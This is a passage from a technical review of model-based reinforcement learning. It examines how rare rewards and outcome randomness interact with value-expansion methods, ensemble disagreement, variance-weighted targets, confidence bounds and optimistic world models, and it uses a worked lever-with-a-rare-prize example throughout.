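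With exact moves, DDPG, fixed-length expansion and STEVE all learned the correct value of the starting position. With noise, all three overestimated it, and the two model-based methods did worse than DDPG. Zhou and colleagues explain that a deterministic model learns the average next state, so it makes the same predictions with and without noise, although the true values differ (about 430 without noise and 380 with it). Their account of this difference is puzzling because they also state that the noisy version takes fewer steps on average, which should reduce the total penalty and raise the value. Still, the overestimation appeared in an experiment with four runs per method, and disagreement between deterministic models cannot correct this kind of error.

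Their own method, risk-averse value expansion (RAVE), replaces the deterministic networks with an ensemble of probabilistic ones. Each network predicts a mean and a variance, and the agent samples from these predictions when it generates a trajectory. The agent then subtracts part of the standard deviation from the mean target for each horizon:

cautious target = mean − α × standard deviation

Finally, it combines the horizons with inverse-variance weights, as in STEVE. The factor α is close to 0 where the model predicts the next state badly and rises as its predictions improve, so the agent explores more at first and becomes cautious later.

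On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, RAVE outperformed STEVE even with α = 0, so sampling from probabilistic models helped even without any caution. With a constant α of 2, performance stabilised quickly but stayed low because the agent explored too little. In a competition to control a simulated human body, an agent trained with RAVE fell in 1.3% of episodes, compared with about 15% for an earlier agent based on DDPG.

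The standard deviation in RAVE includes both outcome randomness and disagreement, which can make the target too low when a rare reward is large. With α = 0.5 and a perfect model, the cautious target in the running example is 1 − 0.5 × 9.95, or about −4, although no outcome is worse than 0. More data would not raise the target, since only outcome randomness is left. If the agent subtracted only the disagreement, the target after one prize in 50 would be 2 − 0.5 × 1.98, or about 1.0, and it would approach the true value with more data.

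Even if the model is correct, a designer may still prefer the first calculation to reduce risk, for example when the rare outcome is a crash and predictable results matter more than a high average.

### High variance with a perfect model

The clearest evidence of false alarms comes from experiments without any model error. In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023) tested value expansion with the physics simulator itself as the model. They used five control tasks, nine runs per setting and horizons from 0 to 30 steps. The agent learned with SAC, whose policy chooses actions partly at random. The simulated physics was deterministic, so all randomness within a trajectory came from the policy.

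To measure the target variance, they saved 25 checkpoints from one training run. At each checkpoint, they took 10,000 state-action pairs from the replay buffer and sampled 100 targets per pair for every horizon. The average target was nearly the same at all horizons, but the variance grew by orders of magnitude as the horizon increased.

In the running example, if the value estimate is exactly right, a target with horizon 0 is always 1, so its variance is 0. If the agent instead uses a perfect model to sample the last step, the target is either 0 or 100, with the same mean of 1 but a variance of 99. The variance rises because the value function averages over the random outcomes, while the rollout samples one of them. Accordingly, Palenicek and colleagues found that the longer rollouts matched the true distribution of returns better, even though their targets varied more.

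This growing variance seemed a likely reason for the study's main finding, that longer horizons soon stop helping. Performance improved over the first few steps but usually peaked at a horizon of five or less, even with a perfect model. Palenicek and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the variance was responsible.

As a first control, they repeated the experiments with DDPG. Its policy and the simulated physics were both deterministic, so a longer horizon added no variance. The benefit of longer horizons still fell off just as before. For the second control, they kept SAC but averaged several sampled targets into one, using 30 samples for value function updates and 10 for policy updates. This also made no qualitative difference.

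The DDPG control is more convincing because it removes the additional variance entirely. Averaging over 30 samples reduces the variance only by a factor of 30, which might not be enough if the variance has grown several hundredfold. Together, the controls make it unlikely that target variance causes the diminishing returns.

Palenicek and colleagues also found nothing unusual in the gradients that train the value function. When they used the rollouts to train the policy directly, the gradients exploded on some tasks, which may explain why long horizons were harmful there. Changing the discount factor made no difference on the one task where they tried it.

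A simpler explanation is that the value function was already about right, since the average targets hardly changed with the horizon. Looking further ahead therefore added almost no information, which also explains why a perfect model was not much better than a learned one. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) extended the study in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* and put the gain from a perfect model at no more than about 20% of final performance. They found no benefit from value expansion on four miniature Atari games.

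These studies show that an agent should not treat the variance of sampled targets as a sign of model error, because the variance can rise steeply even when the model has no errors. The control tasks had deterministic physics and therefore no rare outcomes, so the results don't show that value expansion is useless when an agent has missed a rare event. In that case the value function is wrong, and a model that includes the event could correct it.

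### Disagreement about long-run value

To avoid such false alarms, an agent needs to estimate the disagreement separately. This is easy in the running example because the episode ends after one step. In longer tasks, uncertainty about a later transition also makes the value of every earlier state uncertain. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) handles this with a recursion like the Bellman equation. The recursion adds the uncertainty that arises at each step to the uncertainty of the states that follow, which gives an upper bound on the variance of the value.

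*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) shows that a later, tighter version of this bound can still be too high because it includes some outcome randomness. In the paper's small test problem, it gives a variance of 21.3 for the starting state, while the correct figure is 15.7.

The gap can be much larger for rare transitions. Suppose an agent knows that it will reach a special state with probability 0.01, but does not know whether that state is worth 0 or 200, which it considers equally likely. All other outcomes are worth 0. The starting state is therefore worth either 0 or 2, and the variance of its value is 1. The bound multiplies the special state's variance, 10,000, by the probability of reaching it, which gives 100. The correct calculation multiplies by the square of the probability. The bound thus overstates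 the variance by a factor of 100, and this factor grows as the transition becomes rarer.

Luis and colleagues derive a recursion that gives the exact variance. At each step, they take the total variance of the next state's average value and subtract the outcome randomness that the models predict on average. In this example, this gives 99 − 198 = −99, and adding the 100 from the special state gives the correct variance of 1. The negative term cancels outcome randomness that the recursion would otherwise count as model uncertainty.

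The recursion is exact only if the agent never returns to a state within an episode and the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others. The first condition fails in the continuing version of the running example, where the agent returns to the same state after every step. After one prize in 50, the recursion would give a standard deviation of 14 for the value. The correct figure is 198, because the same probability error recurs on every visit instead of averaging out.

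Despite this limitation, agents that explored using the new estimate lost less reward than those using the older bound in two grid worlds, one of which allowed them to return to earlier states. Luis and colleagues had to give up the exact method when they used neural networks. The one-step uncertainty their theory calls for was often only about 0.001, even where the value functions disagreed strongly, which made it hard for a network to learn. They replaced it with the variance of the value functions' estimates, which gives only an upper bound.

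### Removing disagreement from imagined trajectories

The same separation can improve the imagined experience that Dyna-style agents train on. These agents commonly pick a random member of the ensemble at each step and sample the next state from it. The imagined states then vary too much, because differences between the members add to the environment's real randomness, and this excess variation grows along the trajectory.

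Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, remove this excess with a method called Infoprop. They treat each sampled state as a noisy measurement of the state that the environment would have produced. The average prediction and noise level of the ensemble describe the environment, and the variance of the members' mean predictions describes the measurement error. In one dimension, the method keeps a fraction

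K = outcome variance / (outcome variance + disagreement)

of the sample's deviation from the average prediction. It then adds enough random noise to restore the estimated outcome variance. If the members agree, K is 1 and the sample stays as it is. If they disagree strongly, the sample contains little information about what the environment would have done, so Infoprop mostly replaces it.

The method also measures how much information each step loses in this way, and stops a trajectory if a single step loses too much or the total loss becomes too large. On Hopper, this allowed imagined trajectories of up to 100 steps, compared with about 10 for two earlier methods, and the imagined states still resembled those in the agent's real data. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that their agent performed as well as or better than the stronger of these two methods on several tasks, but its learning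 was unstable on the humanoid task.

Infoprop assumes that the ensemble's average prediction has negligible bias. This would be false in the running example after one prize in 50 tries, because the ensemble's average would be 2 instead of 1. Removing the disagreement between ensemble members would leave that average unchanged and remove the sign that it might be wrong.

The stopping rule could also cut rare events out of the imagined data. Frauenknecht and colleagues set the limit for a single step at the 99th percentile of the losses in the agent's records, so a trajectory ends when it reaches a prediction as uncertain as the worst 1%. This protects the agent from unreliable predictions. But if a rare transition leads to a state the agent has hardly ever visited, predictions there are likely to be among the worst 1%, and the agent would rarely practise what to do from that state.

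## When the variance of value targets hides a model error

A false alarm makes the agent underuse a good model. A missed alarm is usually more harmful, because the agent keeps relying on a wrong model. Rare events cause missed alarms when they are absent from the data, and also when they appear but random outcomes hide the model's error. Two popular methods, which use variance to average targets and to weight training examples, can then make the error larger.

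### Ensembles with a shared gap

In 60.5% of cases, the agent in the running example has observed only zero rewards after 50 visits. If it builds a bootstrap ensemble from these, every member's sample also consists of zeros, so all members estimate the value as 0, whether there are four of them or a thousand. Their disagreement and the reward variance each member predicts are both 0, although the true value is 1 and the true reward variance is 99.

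Osband and Van Roy (2015), in *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration*, trace this failure to the bootstrap itself, which can only redistribute probability among outcomes already in the data. In their test problem, one action always gives a reward of 0.01, while the other gives 1 with probability 0.02 and otherwise 0, so the second has twice the expected reward. The agent tries each action once. With probability 98%, the second gives 0, and from then on every resampled estimate is exactly 0.01 for the first action and 0 for the second. *GuideBoot* (2021) describes the same problem in online advertising, where the bootstrap estimate for an ad without clicks has zero mean and zero variance. Vaswani, Kveton and colleagues (2018), in *New Insights into Bootstrapping for Bandits*, prove that an agent relying on the plain bootstrap can lose reward almost in proportion to the number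 of steps it takes.

The members of a neural ensemble also start from different random parameters, which *Bootstrapped model learning and error correction for planning with uncertainty* (2020) describes as a form of prior. But their predictions keep differing only where the data don't determine the answer. After 50 visits to a state, each with a reward of 0, every network has learned to predict 0 there.

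Even a prize in the buffer does not guarantee that ensemble members will disagree. If the agent has won once in 50 visits, each bootstrap member has a 36.4% chance of drawing no prize, so all four members of an ensemble miss it in 1.8% of cases. Some agents instead include each transition in each member's data with probability 0.5, as in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018). Four such members all miss the prize in 6.3% of cases. More members would solve this problem, but if the buffer contains no prize, only more visits can add one. If each of the four members had its own 50 visits, the chance that at least one saw a prize would be 87%. The chance is the same for 200 pooled visits, so the improvement comes from the extra data, not the ensemble.

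### Errors lost in the noise

When the data do contain the event, the agent might hope to notice its mistake from a high training loss. The usual loss is the mean squared TD error. Let v be the current value estimate and m = E[y] the average TD target. Each TD error then has two parts:

y − v = (y − m) + (m − v)

After squaring and averaging, the cross term 2(m − v) × E[y − m] vanishes because y − m is zero on average. What remains is

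E[(y − v)²] = (m − v)² + Var(y)

The first term is the squared bias of the estimate and the second is the target variance. In the running example, an estimate of 0 has a loss of 100, but the correct estimate of 1 still has a loss of 99. An agent that misses the prize therefore has a loss only 1% higher than one that values the state perfectly.

With limited data, even this difference is unreliable. On a single visit, the squared error of the estimate 0 exceeds that of the estimate 1 by

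y² − (y − 1)² = 2y − 1

which is −1 without a prize and +199 with one. The wrong estimate therefore has the lower loss on 99 visits out of 100. The average difference is 1, but its standard deviation is 19.9, so the agent needs about 1,600 visits before the expected difference is twice its standard error. After fifty zeros, the estimate 0 has a perfect loss of 0, while the correct estimate has a loss of 1.

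The agent also cannot find its worst estimates by comparing losses between states. A state with a fixed reward and an estimate that is off by 9 has a loss of 81, while the state in the running example has a loss of 99 even when its estimate is exactly right.

### The double-sampling problem

The obvious correction is to subtract the target variance and keep only the squared bias. But a single sampled target cannot show how much of its error is bias and how much is chance. The agent needs two targets, y₁ and y₂, from independent draws of the next state and reward after the same state and action. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

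E[(y₁ − v)(y₂ − v)] = (m − v)²

A simulator that can return to an earlier state can provide the second draw. In ordinary experience, an agent observes only one next state per visit, and if its states are camera images or joint angles, it may never be in exactly the same state again. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem.

The correction works badly for rare events, even when two draws are available. With v = 0, the product in the running example is 10,000 if both draws are prizes and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1, the correct squared bias, but 9,999 out of 10,000 pairs give 0.

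It is tempting to take the second draw from the learned model. If the model's average target is m̂, the expected product becomes

(m − v)(m̂ − v)

After fifty zeros, m̂ and v are both 0, so the second factor is 0, and the product would be 0 even on a visit when the agent won the prize. We can't use a model to detect an error in a value estimate if the model has the same error.

Ordinary TD learning avoids part of the problem by holding the target fixed while it updates v. The variance then adds a constant to the loss and doesn't change which estimate is best. An agent that also adjusts the next state's value to reduce the loss will distort that value. Suppose there is no discounting, and the starting state leads to state A with probability 0.01 and to state B otherwise. A then gives a reward of 100, and B gives 0.

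| | Start | State A | State B | Average squared TD error per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| Values with the lowest loss | 1 | 50.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 |

Bringing the values of A and B closer together reduces the target variance, so the agent halves its loss by valuing the prize state at about half its worth.

### Confident but wrong

As STEVE does, an agent can combine several targets for the same state by weighting each with the inverse of its variance. Suppose it has made 49 visits without a prize and trained its value functions on them many times. The value functions agree closely on 0, with a variance of 0.04. The agent then wins on the 50th visit, and its updated reward models predict 2, with a variance of 4. The combined target is

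(2/4 + 0/0.04) / (1/4 + 1/0.04) = 0.5/25.25 ≈ 0.02

The value functions get 99% of the weight, so the combined target is 0.02, while the true value is 1. A plain average would have given exactly 1, but only by luck.

Both targets are wrong by 1, but the weights depend only on their variances because Buckman and colleagues leave out the bias. If the two targets had average errors of +1 and −1 and the same variances as above, the best weight for the model's target would be about 25%, but inverse-variance weighting gives it 1%.

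The weights can also introduce a bias of their own. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), which deals with estimating players' results in games, notes that this bias depends on the correlation between the weights and the estimates. Rare rewards create exactly such a correlation. If the agent has won a prize of 100 on a fraction p̂ of n visits, then

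estimated value = 100 × p̂

estimated variance of that value = 100² × p̂(1 − p̂) / n

When the estimated probability p̂ of a rare event is small, the estimated variance rises with p̂, so inverse-variance weighting gives low estimates of p̂ more weight. Suppose a prize is worth 100, and one set of 50 visits contains one prize while another contains three. The value estimates are 2 and 6, with variances of 3.9 and 11.3, and their weighted average is 3.0. The pooled data contain four prizes in 100 visits, which gives a value of 4. If the event were a crash with a reward of −100, the weighted average would be −3.0 instead of −4. In both cases the agent gives the rare event too little influence. A set with no events has an estimated variance of 0 and would get infinite weight unless the designer added a constant to the variance.

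The 2026 paper avoids this bias in its own estimator by assuming Gaussian priors, which make the estimated uncertainty depend on the inputs and not on the results. This helps little with a prize, because the true variance of the reward depends on how often the prize occurs.

### Giving noisy targets less weight in training

Inverse variances can also determine how strongly each transition affects a value function during training. Mai, Mani and Paull (2022), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty Estimation*, propose such a method for model-free agents, called inverse-variance reinforcement learning. They use two different variances, one in each part of the loss:

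- The first part is a squared TD error with weight 1/(γ²σ² + ξ), normalised over the batch. Here σ² is the uncertainty in the value of the sampled next state and action, which the agent estimates with an ensemble of five networks. Each network predicts both a mean and a variance.
- The second part is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, with a learned noise variance for the current state and action that includes the randomness of the environment and the policy.

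The constant ξ prevents a few targets with low estimated variance from dominating a batch. Mai and colleagues adjust it to keep the effective batch size, (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, from falling below a chosen minimum.

The second part reduces the weight of the state in the running example. Once the network has learned the correct variance of 99, a sample from this state gets 1/99 of the weight of a sample with variance 1. Suppose the network can't yet distinguish this state from an equally common one that is worth 0 and has a noise variance of 1. It would value both at 0.5 with equal weights, but at 0.01 with inverse-variance weights. A network that can distinguish them could still learn the correct values, but the low weight may slow its learning about the prize.

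A good argument for these weights is that a single reward from a noisy state contains less information about the average than one from a quiet state. *WIMLE* (2026) describes a method that weights transitions by the inverse of their total predicted variance. It proves that, for value functions that are linear in a set of features, inverse-variance weights give the most precise parameters of any linear unbiased method, whether the variance comes from random outcomes or from model uncertainty. However, even when the parameters are precise overall, the estimated value of the one state with a large rare reward can still be imprecise. The theorem also assumes the variances are known, but an agent that has seen only rewards of 0 will estimate a variance of 0.

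*WIMLE* also shows that positive weights leave the correct values unchanged. This holds if every outcome of a state and action gets the same weight, but the first part of Mai and colleagues' loss uses the uncertainty at the sampled next state, which can differ between outcomes. Suppose the prize is a state worth 100. The agent has rarely been there, so the variance of its value is 400, while the usual next state is worth 0 with a variance of 1. Without discounting, and with ξ = 0, the best-fitting value of the starting state is

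(0.01 × 100/400) / (0.01/400 + 0.99/1) ≈ 0.0025

instead of 1. With ξ = 100 it would be 0.20. In their derivation, Mai and colleagues start from the average uncertainty over all possible next states, which would be the same for both outcomes and so cause no bias. They then use the sampled uncertainty as a substitute. SUNRISE, an earlier method they compare with theirs, keeps all weights between 0.5 and 1, which would limit the damage here to an estimate of about 0.5.

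The method often speeds up learning. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, it needed a median of 227 episodes to reach the target score, compared with 305 for an ensemble without the weights. On a pole-balancing task with noise, it needed 112 episodes instead of 174. It also improved on the unweighted ensemble in all five simulated robot tasks, although SUNRISE had a higher average score on one of them after 200,000 steps. Most of these results are averages over 25 runs.

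On MountainCar, however, the method needed 163 episodes and the unweighted ensemble 149. Mai and colleagues explain that the difficulty is finding the state that gives a reward, and that the other states contain little information that the weighting could use. None of their tasks has a large reward that arrives at random once in a hundred attempts, so the experiments do not show how the method would handle such a reward.

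### Adding the range of possible rewards

An agent can guard against variance it hasn't observed by using a bound that includes the range of possible rewards. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove one for independent samples. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and n visits have an average reward ȳ and a sample variance V, then with probability at least 1 − δ

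true mean ≤ ȳ + √[2V ln(2/δ)/n] + 7R ln(2/δ) / [3(n − 1)]

After 50 zeros, the first two terms are 0. With R = 100 and 95% confidence, the third is 7 × 100 × 3.69/147, or 17.6, so the bound easily allows for the true value of 1. The third term is necessary because the sample variance may be far too low. Maurer and Pontil also bound the true standard deviation, and after 50 identical rewards their formula allows it to be as high as 35. The true standard deviation in the running example is 9.95.

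The table compares their bound with Hoeffding's inequality, an older bound that uses the range but ignores the variance:

| Data | Hoeffding upper bound | Empirical Bernstein upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| No prize in 50 visits | 17.3 | 17.6 |
| One prize in 50 visits | 19.3 | 25.0 |
| 50 prizes in 5,000 visits | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Measuring the variance gives no advantage with 50 visits, and helps only once the agent has enough data to estimate the variance well. According to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a later result by Gao and Zhou lets n replace n − 1 in the last term, but this only reduces 17.6 to 17.2. For fifty zeros, the exact limit of 5.8 is much tighter.

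These bounds keep the agent from being certain that there is no prize, but they do not help it find one. The range term depends only on R and the number of visits, so after fifty zeros, a lever that can give a prize has the same bound as one that never does. The agent would need about 860 visits without a prize to bring the bound down to 1.

R also has to come from outside the data. If the agent used the range of rewards it had seen, R would be 0 and so would the bound. Pananjady and Wainwright's data-based bound has the same weakness when the agent takes the span of values from its own experience. Designers often know R because they wrote the reward function. But in a long task the relevant range is that of the whole TD target, which can be as large as R/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, this is 10,000, and the range term after 50 visits rises to about 1,760, while the true value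 in the continuing example is only 100.

If nobody knows the range, the agent can try to learn it, but *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (Hadiji and Stoltz, 2020) proves that it then can't match the regret guarantees possible with a known range. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the best action. When the range is known, an algorithm can keep its regret after T steps to the order of ln T on any fixed problem and √T in the worst case. When the range is unknown, an algorithm that achieves √T in the worst case must have regret of at least order √T on fixed problems too. After a million steps, ln T is about 14 and √T is 1,000, so the difference is large even though the bounds leave out constants.

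### Keeping ensemble members apart

Another remedy is to build disagreement into the ensemble. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer give each member a fixed, randomly generated network, called a prior function, and add its output to that of a trainable network to get the member's prediction. The trainable network learns to compensate for the prior function where there are data, so the members come to agree there, but elsewhere their predictions still differ because their prior functions do. An ordinary ensemble trained on data without rewards may predict 0 everywhere, but with prior functions some members will probably predict a positive value for a state the agent hasn't visited.

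This helps with rarely visited states, but not with rare outcomes in frequently visited ones. In the running example, after fifty zeros, each trainable network has cancelled its prior function in that state, so all members predict 0. Osband and colleagues note that members with enough capacity and training will agree wherever they have data.

A version with added noise can preserve some disagreement. Each member trains on rewards to which the agent has added random Gaussian noise of variance σ². For a linear model with a suitable penalty, Osband and colleagues prove that this produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior distribution. For a single state with prior variance λ, the posterior variance is

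1 / (n/σ² + 1/λ)

With σ² = 99, λ = 100 and n = 50, this variance is 1.94, so the standard deviation is 1.4. The disagreement would be similar in size to the error of 1. But the designer has to supply the value of σ², because an agent that has seen only zeros in fifty samples would estimate it as 0. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, Osband and colleagues resample the data instead of adding Gaussian noise so that the noise can differ between states, but resampling fifty zeros produces no noise.

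Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, also produces a spread of predictions, but this spread can be a poor guide to how much the agent knows. Osband and colleagues prove that, with a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the entire dataset doesn't change the optimal network's spread. The spread would therefore be the same after 5,000 zeros as after 50.

Disagreement between ensemble members can also disappear when values are passed back to earlier states. If two members value the next state at 0 and 200 and both train on the average target, they will both value the earlier state at 100. Osband and colleagues avoid this by training each member only on targets from its own value function, so the members' estimates for the earlier state still differ.

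When a state is familiar but one of its outcomes is missing from the data, artificial data work better than prior functions. Osband and Van Roy add invented records to the real ones before resampling. In their two-action problem, they give each action one artificial reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In 20 simulations of each variant, agents without artificial data generally failed to learn which action was better with any of three resampling methods, and artificial data greatly improved their choices. *Garbage In, Reward Out* (2018) chooses invented rewards that make the resampled average optimistic with high probability, and *GuideBoot* creates fake successes and failures with the same inputs as real samples.

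In the running example, if the agent added one invented reward of 0 and one of 100 to its fifty zeros, the bootstrap members' estimates would average 1.9 with a standard deviation of 1.9, which reasonably describes what the agent knows. But this depends on the invented reward being the right size. If the designer expected a prize of 10 and used that instead of 100, the average and standard deviation would both be about 0.19, and the true value of 1 would be more than four standard deviations above the average.

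## How the agent's behaviour preserves or corrects the error

The agent uses its model to choose actions, so a wrong model can lead it away from the data that would correct the mistake. The model may then stay wrong even as the agent keeps collecting data.

### Why underestimates last

Suppose the agent in the running example can either pull a lever, which is worth 1, or take a safe reward of 0.5. It pulls the lever 50 times. From then on it always takes the action with the higher estimated value, and it updates the lever's estimate after every pull. If it won a prize in those 50 pulls, the estimate is at least 2, so it keeps pulling and the estimate moves towards 1. If all 50 pulls returned 0, the estimate is 0. The agent then takes the safe reward on every step, so the estimate stays at 0.

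An agent that wins an early prize may still give up on the lever. With one prize in 50 pulls, it gives up if the next 150 or so bring no prize, because its estimate then drops below 0.5. About 30% of these agents eventually give up, including those that do so after later runs without a prize. Overall, about 70% of agents settle for the safe reward with too low an estimate of the lever's value, and the other 30% learn the correct value, so none overestimates it permanently.

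An overestimate reduces the agent's reward only temporarily. If the lever gave its reward only once in 500 pulls, each pull would be worth 0.2 on average. An agent that won once in its first 50 pulls would make about 250 more on average before switching to the safe reward, losing a total of 75. Underestimating the good lever loses 0.5 on every step, so after 150 steps it becomes the larger loss.

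With rare disasters, the agent also corrects overestimated values and keeps underestimated ones, but an underestimated value now comes from a probability that is too high. Suppose the lever gives a reward of −100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, and the alternative always gives −1.5. An agent that has seen no disaster keeps pulling the lever and learns the true probability by experiencing disasters. An agent that has seen one disaster in 50 pulls estimates the lever's value at −2 and avoids it from then on. Agents therefore tend to keep underestimating the probability of prizes and overestimating the probability of disasters.

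Control theorists call this the closed-loop identification problem, and Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, point out that current world models inherit it. The standard procedure fits the most likely model and then acts as if it were true. In 1974, Mandl proved that the model converges to the truth if any two candidate models make different predictions for every state and action, so that whatever the agent does helps to tell them apart. This fails even for a choice between two levers. Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 that without the condition, the model is only certain to become correct for the actions that the final policy π takes:

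p̂(s′|s,π(s)) = p(s′|s,π(s))

The agent that always takes the safe reward predicts it perfectly, so it never gets a TD error that would make it reconsider the lever. The equation also explains why any lasting error in the model's highest value must be an underestimate. The model values the final policy correctly and rates no other policy higher, so its highest value is one the agent can actually achieve, which can't exceed the true optimum.

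### Fixed data and the best-looking action

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset corrects neither underestimates nor overestimates. It avoids the actions it underestimates, and it keeps choosing the ones it overestimates because the results never enter its data.

Fixed data also preserve the upward bias that comes from picking the lever with the best record. Suppose the data contain 50 pulls of each of 20 levers, all with a true value of 1. On average, about 8 of the levers will have paid out. The chance that none has is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000, so the planner almost certainly predicts a value of at least 2. In 85% of datasets, at least one lever has paid out twice or more, giving it an estimated value of 4 or more. The highest of the 20 estimates averages 4.2.

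This is harmless as long as all the levers are equally good. But if the agent could also choose a safe reward of 3, in 85% of datasets it would choose a lever worth 1 instead. An agent that kept updating its estimates would lower its estimate for each overestimated lever as it tried them, and eventually choose the safe reward. With fixed data, the agent keeps predicting a reward of at least 4 even though it receives 1 on average. Recording 5,000 pulls of each lever would reduce the average highest estimate to about 1.3. In longer tasks the error also spreads, because algorithms such as Q-learning use the highest estimated value among the next actions in their TD targets.

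### Making the model optimistic

An agent that keeps acting can correct overestimates, so it can afford to be optimistic. Kumar and Becker proposed a way to do this in 1982. Instead of the most likely model, the agent picks the model p that maximises

α(t) × J*(p) + average of log p(s′|s,a) over the t recorded transitions

where J*(p) is the expected reward of the best policy if p were true. The weight α(t) must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that t × α(t) grows without limit.

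This brings the agent back to the lever it abandoned after fifty zeros, provided that its list of possible outcomes includes the prize. As the agent collects safe rewards, the fifty zeros make up a shrinking share of the average, and with α(t) = 0.01/√t their influence shrinks faster than the optimism does. After about 3,100 steps, the best-scoring model gives the prize a probability of about 0.1, so the agent pulls the lever again. Another zero delays the next pull, but the agent never stops trying. If no prize has appeared by step t, the agent has made about 0.9√t pulls. That is 900 pulls after a million steps, and the chance of getting that far without a prize is only about 0.02%.

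Searching through all possible models is impractical with neural networks, so Mete and colleagues add a term to the training loss of two existing agents, DreamerV3 and STORM:

L = −α Σ Aₗ log p̂(sₗ₊₁|sₗ,aₗ) − η Σ H(p̂)

The sums run over the steps of an imagined trajectory. The advantage Aₗ measures how much the imagined return exceeded the value estimate. The loss makes the transition more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. The entropy H measures how spread out the predicted outcomes are, and rewarding it keeps the model from becoming certain too early.

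Mete and colleagues keep α fixed at 0.0001 in their main experiments, although the theory requires it to shrink. A fixed α can keep the agent pulling the lever forever, even if there is no prize, as long as the agent considers one possible. Under Kumar and Becker's formula, it would spend about 0.9% of its steps on the lever with α = 0.0001. With α = 0.1, it would pull the lever on every step, because its model would give the prize a probability of at least 0.9 however many pulls had given no reward. The α values that produce this behaviour depend on the size of the rewards, which Optimistic DreamerV3 rescales, but Mete and colleagues also found that α = 0.1 greatly reduced performance.

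The neural version is also weaker than the formula. It adjusts only transitions the model has generated, so it cannot restore an outcome the model never samples. It also relies on predicted rewards, so it would make false positives like those Lee and colleagues found in Crafter even more attractive to the agent.

On Atari100K, a benchmark of 26 video games with about two hours of play each, Optimistic DreamerV3 reached a mean score of 152.68% of human performance, compared with 97.45% for DreamerV3. Nearly all of this gain comes from two games, Krull (about 31 of the 55 percentage points) and Up N Down (about 23). In Krull, the median score across runs fell from 8,955 to 7,215 while the mean doubled, so a few very good runs must account for the increase. The optimistic agent had a higher mean score than DreamerV3 in 14 of the 26 games and a lower one in 11.

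Results on tasks with sparse rewards are more relevant here:

| Task | Standard agent | Optimistic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot Swingup Sparse, from joint positions and speeds (DreamerV3) | 8.4 | 34.6 |
| Cartpole Swingup Sparse, from positions and speeds (DreamerV3) | 664 | 747 |
| Private Eye (DreamerV3) | 894 | 1,676 |
| Freeway (DreamerV3) | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway (STORM) | 0 | 6.4 |

The improvement on Acrobot is convincing because the median also rose, from 1.5 to 28. In Private Eye, the median stayed at 100, far below the human score of 69,571. These results suggest that mild optimism helps agents find rewards in rarely visited places. None of the experiments measures how often the imagined rewards do not occur, or whether an agent returns to a familiar action that has a rare, random reward.

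### Values of states that cannot occur

Trying an action corrects an overestimate only if the agent can reach the state whose value is wrong. A learned model can predict states that don't exist, and no experience will correct their values. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee et al., 2020) calls these hallucinated values, and uses the same term for the values of real states that the agent has visited too rarely to learn about.

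The BorderWorld test environment is a grid surrounded by a border that the agent can never enter. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. In most of the grid, moving west lowers the agent's x-coordinate by one, and a neural model tends to extend this rule to the cells beside the border. It then predicts a step into the border, where values depend only on how the designer initialised the value function and how that function generalises. If the initial values are high, the agent learns from imagined experience to walk into the border.

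Real attempts provide correct targets, but the imagined ones can outweigh them. Suppose the correct target for moving west is 0.5, the hallucinated target is 1, and the agent makes ten imagined updates for every real one. If all updates have the same small step size, the estimate settles at (0.5 + 10 × 1)/11, or about 0.95. Aminmansour and colleagues accept that the agent may eventually correct its model in such a simple world, because the high value keeps leading it back to where the model is wrong. They consider this kind of correction unrealistic in complex environments.

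One solution is to run the model backwards. A predecessor model takes a state and an action and predicts which state came before. The agent starts from a state it has visited, simulates one or more steps leading up to it, and updates the value of the simulated earlier state towards the simulated rewards plus the value of the visited state. An impossible state may still get a wrong value, but the agent never uses that value as a target for a real state.

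In BorderWorld, three earlier kinds of Dyna agent failed when the model was imperfect, while the new one did not. The same pattern appeared in three standard benchmarks, which is stronger evidence because nobody designed them to produce hallucinated values. But the new method also passes rewards back over several steps at once, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the improvement.

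A predecessor model has its own problem when outcomes are random. In the running example, it can correctly predict that the prize came from the starting state, but this prediction does not include how often the starting state leads to the prize, which is only once in 100 visits. If the agent ran the model backwards equally often from the prize and from the ending without one, it would learn a value of 50 for the starting state. The algorithm also prioritises transitions with large TD errors, which would favour the prize.

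### Rewards for states that cannot occur

The reward function must also assign rewards to the impossible states a model predicts. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates this with Shooter, a simple video game. The player loses 1 point per shot and earns 10 for hitting a target, or 20 for hitting its centre. The explosion on the screen shows which kind of hit it was. The model predicts each pixel from the area around it, and if this area is too small, it draws the explosion wrongly. A reward function that follows the rules of the game gives 0 for a malformed explosion, so in the model, shooting only loses points.

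No amount of real data can determine the correct reward for this picture, because it never appears in the real game. Talvitie's answer is that it should match the reward the agent would really have received at that moment. Imagine running the model and the environment side by side with the same actions, producing model states zₜ and real states sₜ. The average error in the T-step values is then at most

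Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × E|R(sₜ,aₜ) − R̂(zₜ,aₜ)|, for t from 1 to T

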